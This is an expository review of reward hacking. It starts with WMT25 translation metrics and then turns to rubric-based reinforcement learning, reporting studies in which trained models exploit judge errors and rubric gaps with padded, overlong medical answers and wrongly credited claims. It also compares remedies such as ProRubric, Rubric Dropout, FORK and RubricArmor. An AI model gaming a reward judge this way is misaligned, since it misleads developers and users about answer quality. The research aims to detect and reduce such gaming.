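In their preliminary report on the 2025 automatic ranking, the organisers warned that it might again favour systems that choose among candidates in this way, and said that the human ranking would replace it (Kocmi et al., 2025). For most languages, the automatic ranking now combined five metrics: two language models acting as judges and three networks trained to imitate human ratings. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the human-evaluated language pairs.

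The system's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning. Part of the reward came from a larger version of one of the five metrics, and the rest came from a language-model judge that used the same method as two of the others. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) say in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that this may explain why people ranked the system lower. In the table, an automatic rank of 1 is the best, and people scored the translations from 0 to 100.

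| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT: automatic rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score | System people rated highest | Its automatic rank | Its human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | Algharb | 4.2 | 88.4 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 70.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 78.8 |
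| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |

The gap ranges from negligible in Chinese to very large in Egyptian Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the winners in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT won ten pairs among systems with published weights and at most 20 billion parameters.

Optimisation can't be the whole explanation. In Egyptian Arabic, human judges scored nine of the 18 machine systems below 4, yet six of those nine ranked above GPT-4.1 on the automatic metrics. The metrics evidently didn't measure something that made the translations unacceptable to readers, possibly the use of standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the organisers ranked systems only by chrF++, a hand-written formula that counts shared words and sequences of characters. Shy-hunyuan-MT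 came first there too, but people gave it 4.8 and Gemini 9.8. A bias in the learned metrics can't explain that gap, because the Maasai ranking didn't use them.

Using metrics to choose translations doesn't always widen the gap either. Wenyiil also used both reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding, and human judges ranked it joint first for English to Ukrainian, although its automatic rank was only 3.5.

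These comparisons are between finished systems that differ in many ways. Measuring the metric's effect would require training the same system with and without it, as the 2011 workshop did with its shared version of Joshua.

### From Meteor to COMET

Denkowski and Lavie could see that Meteor's α was 0.85 and replace it with 0.5, a remedy that worked in the automatic tests. It doesn't transfer directly to a network, which has no single number for the balance between precision and recall. The network's developers have to look for such biases by testing it on specially made translations.

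Kocmi and colleagues tested one suspected loophole in CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that scores translations without a reference. Language models sometimes copy part of the original text instead of translating it, and a metric that compares meanings might reward that. Human translations scored 0.55, half-and-half mixtures of translation and original text scored 0.38, and untranslated originals scored 0.23, so copying lowered the score, at least in this test. A similar test with padded translations would have exposed the bias in Meteor's Ranking version before anyone trained a system against it.

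A second metric can help if it makes different mistakes. The TER score immediately showed a change in the systems trained against the Ranking version, though it exaggerated the harm. Metrics trained on similar human ratings may share their errors, so adding more of them provides less protection than their number suggests. The five metrics at WMT25 did often disagree about individual paragraphs. For about a quarter of the paragraphs, two metrics ranked the translation at least 60% of the full ranking apart. Developers could send those paragraphs to human readers first, but they would also need to check some on which the metrics agree, because all five could be wrong about the same translation.

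## What happens when weighted rubrics are used to train language models?

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train language models on tasks where a program can't check the quality of an answer, such as giving medical advice. A rubric lists criteria for the answer to a particular prompt and gives each one a weight. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Training on a rubric therefore means optimising a model against an evaluation formula whose components are the judge's marks.

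### How marks become a reward

If requirement *i* has the weight *wᵢ*, and the judge's mark *sᵢ* is 1 or 0, the reward is usually

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. The divisor includes only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive requirement and avoids every fault scores 1. Totals below 0 count as 0.

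Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. One rubric requirement, with a weight of 5, is to say clearly that the baby needs to see a doctor now. Six others, each with a weight of 1, cover easy extras such as a reminder to offer fluids. An answer that includes all the extras but misses the critical point scores 6/11, or 0.55, while one that makes only the critical point scores 5/11, or 0.45. Raising the critical weight to 7 would reverse the ranking, but adding two more easy requirements with a weight of 1 would restore it.

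In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, often 8 or 16. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If chatty answers get higher rewards than blunt ones, the model learns to be chatty.

### When the judge is wrong

A rubric reward can mislead because the judge marks a requirement as met when it isn't, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. The training judge was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the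 answers against the same rubrics, but their marks weren't used in training.

On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the three on 92% of the requirements. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it wrongly marked 10% of all medical requirements as met.

Even at that error rate, training favours responses that the judge wrongly passes. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the requirements that the judge had newly begun to pass and calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Medical runs with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same increase under GPT-4o-mini.

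The researchers sorted 53,447 of these wrong passes. In 36%, the answer met only some parts of a requirement that had several. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state. In the remaining 29%, it accepted related content that did not meet the requirement. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same. Splitting compound requirements might prevent the first kind, but it would also give the model being trained more small items to earn credit for.

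Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark with requirements written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

This decline did not show in GPT-4o-mini's own marks, which rose until the end of training. The researchers found a warning signal that was cheaper than a panel of stronger judges. They had the model being trained write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

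### When the rubric is incomplete

The better judge didn't solve the whole problem. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

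The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 requirements and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or for leaving something out. A rubric's writer can easily list facts that an answer should contain, but can't foresee every way it could be wrong or padded. Training raised the share of "contain" requirements that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "correct or leave out" requirements it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became much longer and made more false claims. Meteor's Ranking version had a similar bias, since it rewarded recall heavily and hardly penalised padding.

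Comparing the four runs gives a rough idea of how much of the drop in quality came from the judge. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The fall was 58% smaller with the better judge in medicine and 81% smaller in science. Gaps in the rubric can't account for all of the remaining fall, because GPT-OSS-120B also made mistakes. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so some of the difference between judges could be luck.

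### Changing how the requirements are combined

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. If the model meets requirement *i* with probability *pᵢ*, its expected reward (with positive weights only) is Σ*wᵢpᵢ*/Σ*wᵢ*. Raising any of these probabilities therefore increases the expected reward at a fixed rate set by that requirement's weight, however easy the requirement is to learn and whatever else the answer contains. Learning to include a reminder about fluids is much easier than learning when a fever is an emergency, so the model can raise its reward faster by learning reminders.

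The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics from RubricHub, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used, and then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on requirements specific to each prompt, like those in training. Appropriateness is the score on requirements agreed on by physicians and not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' requirements for that case.

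The researchers found the incentive before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward.

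Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the requirements into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. A group adds its combined weight to the score only if the answer meets all its requirements, and otherwise earns nothing. Suppose the critical requirement about the baby shares a group with two of the easy ones, making that group worth 7 of the 11 points. The chatty answer now scores 4/11 and the blunt one scores 0, while an answer that meets only the critical requirement and the two easy ones grouped with it scores 7/11.

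Grouping also changes what is worth learning. If the model meets the requirements independently, raising *pᵢ* in group *k* pays

$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l}\prod_{j\neq i}p_j,$$

where *W* is the combined weight of a group and the product covers the other requirements in group *k*. Suppose the model makes the critical point 10% of the time and meets each partner 90% of the time. Improving on the critical point then pays nine times as much as improving on a partner, compared with five times as much under the plain sum.

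ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause that cancels the group's points for a specific failure, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers changed one feature at a time to find out which ones mattered. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
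| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same requirements in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same requirements, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference, though the researchers tried only one other set of weights. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the learning. Grouping the requirements without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score recovered 10.7.

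This is good evidence that the weighted sum does harm, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the arithmetic, because the judge gives one verdict on a whole group instead of a mark for each requirement and so may also make different mistakes. ProRubric still lost 17 points compared with the untrained model, partly because the groups are added together, so extra material can still raise the score. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Missing requirements could explain some of the remaining loss, as Mahmoud and colleagues suspected.

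Strict gates also make learning harder. When the researchers put all the requirements in one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, which gave the model nothing to learn from in those sets. Partial credit within each group scored 36.3 for appropriateness, about the same as all-or-nothing credit. In science, regrouping the requirements in their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

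### Leaving out requirements at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric as it is but ignore a random part of it at each training step. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining requirements, so the scores stay comparable.

Randomly dropping requirements during training can weaken compensation. Under the full rubric, the chatty answer beats the blunt one by 6 to 5. If dropout removes two of the seven requirements at random, the critical one remains five times out of seven, and the blunt answer then wins by 5 to 4. In the other two cases, the chatty answer wins by 5 to 0. The chatty answer still leads on average, but GRPO rescales the rewards within each set of answers, so the size of the lead doesn't matter when only these two kinds of answer occur. Training then favours the blunt answer more often than not. This effect depends on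 the critical requirement's large weight, and dropout can't add a requirement that the rubric lacks.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored the trained models' answers to prompts from other benchmarks. In medicine, Claude's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The table gives Claude's scores for that model.

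| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% ignored | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. Stopping at the peak with the full rubric would have produced a better model than training to the end with dropout. But finding the peak requires a judge like Claude, which costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, ignoring 60% of the requirements was slightly worse than ignoring none.

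Near-duplicate requirements weaken the method. If two requirements reward the same thing and each is dropped half the time, both are dropped at once only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar requirements together, which improved the late scores further.

### Reweighting by disagreement

POW3R, which Tyagi and others proposed in 2026, changes the weights during training, giving more weight to requirements on which the sampled answers differ most. This is reasonable as a way to speed up learning, because a requirement that every answer meets doesn't help rank them.

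In the one medical run by Yang and colleagues, however, POW3R's late score was 27.0%, lower than the 28.2% without a remedy. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 42.2% of the requirements with POW3R, compared with 40.4% without it. Yang and colleagues suspect that answers often differ most on the requirements the model is just learning to exploit, so POW3R increases the reward for exploiting them. One run at the default settings is weak evidence, but three of POW3R's developers took part in the study, so it wasn't a rival's test.

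### Penalising padding and false claims

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found that increasing the weight rubrics give to errors barely helped. They tested this as a baseline for their own method, FORK, which treats the rubric score as recall, *R*, and adds a measure of precision, *P*.

A program splits the answer into sentences. For each sentence, a judge decides whether it is factually correct and which requirements it helps to meet. Each requirement has one credit to share equally among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. A sentence counts as necessary if its credits reach a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. *P* is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward is

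$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}.$$

This is the same weighted harmonic mean as in Meteor, with α = β²/(1 + β²). Suppose six of an answer's ten sentences count towards precision and its recall is 0.60. With β = 1, the reward is 0.60. Now suppose the model adds ten sentences, only one of which counts, and recall rises to 0.70. Precision drops to 7/20, or 0.35, and the reward drops to 0.47.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts and used GPT-5.4 to evaluate the results. The preferences in the table are GPT-5.4's overall judgements, made without the rubric.

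| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier weights on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general requirements added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
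| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two added requirements were that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim be correct. In a long rubric, the other items could outweigh these two. Rewarding the judge's overall preference worked almost as well as FORK, as measured by GPT-5.4's preference, but recall was lower.

When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean of precision and recall with a plain average, recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, because the model made up for missing content with higher precision.

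### Repairing the text of the rubric

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, for finding and fixing loopholes in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every requirement. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but says it is in Asia. If a separate judge confirms that the fault is serious, another model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points. A reviewing model checks that the valid requirements are still there, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

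Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. The original rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 70.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets, and the repaired rubrics did so in 77.1%. The best competing method reached 74.0%. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer, so the improvement came from better requirements rather than additional ones. When the attacking model only described possible faults without writing an answer, the figure was 71.7%.

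*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces RubricForge, a method that searches for rubric text that makes a judge's verdicts match verified records of whether AI agents completed customer-service and shopping tasks. This is similar to how Yao and colleagues fitted rubric weights to test results for coding agents, except that RubricForge changes the rubric's wording.

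On new customer-service tasks, the judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts with a generic rubric and 11.5% with Quinn and colleagues' rubric. That is a reduction of about a third, though the paper's summary reports roughly half. The judge's verdicts under the two rubrics differed on only three attempts, and the difference in overall agreement with the outcomes isn't statistically significant. Quinn and colleagues used the rubric only to evaluate agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would remain reliable if someone trained an agent to score well on it.

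The six remedies also differ in how much extra work they require.

| Remedy | What it changes | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | How the marks combine | A model regroups and rewrites each rubric once |
| Rubric Dropout | Which requirements count at each step | Almost none |
| POW3R | The weights during training | Little, because it uses marks the judge has already given |
| FORK | The formula, by adding precision | The judge checks every sentence of every sampled answer |
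| RubricArmor | The requirements | At least six model calls for each successful repair |
| RubricForge | The judge's rubric text | Someone has to collect attempts with verified outcomes |

### The same failure without training the model

A developer can also exploit a judge by changing only a model's prompt. In Wahi's example, the revised prompt copied the judge's vocabulary. His figures for that case come from his earlier report on the production system, and he presents them as evidence of exploitation, not as a controlled estimate of its size. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the search to remove correct compliance rules from the prompt.

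That system included test cases with deliberately wrong reference answers. A model that reasons normally should fail them, so a pass is a reason to investigate whether it has seen the answers. These cases can expose leaked labels, but they wouldn't necessarily catch a prompt that only copies words the judge scores highly. Developers need a separate measure of the task to catch that, such as precision at finding defects, which the revised prompt left unchanged.

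### Where rubric training helped

Writing is the clearest success. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different developers compared answers without a rubric and preferred the untrained model in 0% and 1.4% of pairs. The smaller model's score on WritingBench, a separate benchmark, rose from 49.2 to 64.6. The researchers don't know why writing improved while medicine got worse. They suggest that a model may work extra material into a piece of writing instead of adding it at the end.

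Some gains also appear on questions with known answers, where scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. Training on science rubrics raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 41.1 to 44.7 for the smaller model and from 42.9 to 49.8 for the larger one. Training on medical rubrics didn't help with medical exam questions, where scores fell from 65.2 to 62.6 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 68.9 for the larger one. Results on single benchmarks varied considerably between training runs, so the small differences are weak evidence of a real change.

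The models trained with RubricArmor's rubrics also improved on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions. Their win rates rose from 15.6% to 24.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 28.9% to 33.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 40.0% to 42.4% for Qwen3-4B. These rates are adjusted for answer length, so longer answers don't explain the gains. However, GPT-4.1 was the only judge, and it may share preferences with GPT-4.1-mini, which checked answers against the rubrics during the repairs.

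Fine-tuning on example answers sometimes worked about as well as training with rubric rewards. ProRubric fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's example answers, and the model scored 63.9 on WritingBench, close to the 64.6 from rubric training. Its medical appropriateness score was 66.3, above even the untrained model's. But the larger model lost 12 points on GPQA after the same kind of fine-tuning.

### How far to trust the final judges

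In all the training experiments, language models made the comparisons that showed a loss of quality. The three models that Mahmoud and colleagues used were checked most thoroughly. On individual requirements, they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with each other. This agreement supports the finding about the training judge's errors more than the finding about gaps in the rubric, because the second finding depends on the models' overall preferences.

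*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that whether training appears to improve a model's answers can depend on the judge. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science they disagreed, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Ryu and colleagues used one judge, GPT-5.4, with the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, so their medical results aren't fully independent confirmation. With different instructions, FORK's win rate against the untrained model rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, but the win rate of a variant that measured precision with requirements written for each prompt rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, overtaking FORK. Ryu and colleagues left the ordinary weighted sum out of this comparison, so the size of its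 loss under the new instructions is unknown.

In the dropout experiments, Claude came from a different developer than the training judge, which makes shared preferences less likely. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in one judge couldn't make its score fall while the other judge's score rises, but they concede that a bias that changes with the model's answers could. They also trained only one model per setting.

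RubricForge has the most trustworthy criterion, because the task environment records whether each agent succeeded, but its main result rests on three attempts.

The medical evidence is also narrow. All four studies that found a decline in medicine trained their models on RubricHub, whose rubrics were written by language models. Rubrics written by doctors might leave fewer gaps. Doctors wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to being correct or leaving things out, compared with 8.6% in RubricHub. However, these studies used HealthBench only for testing.
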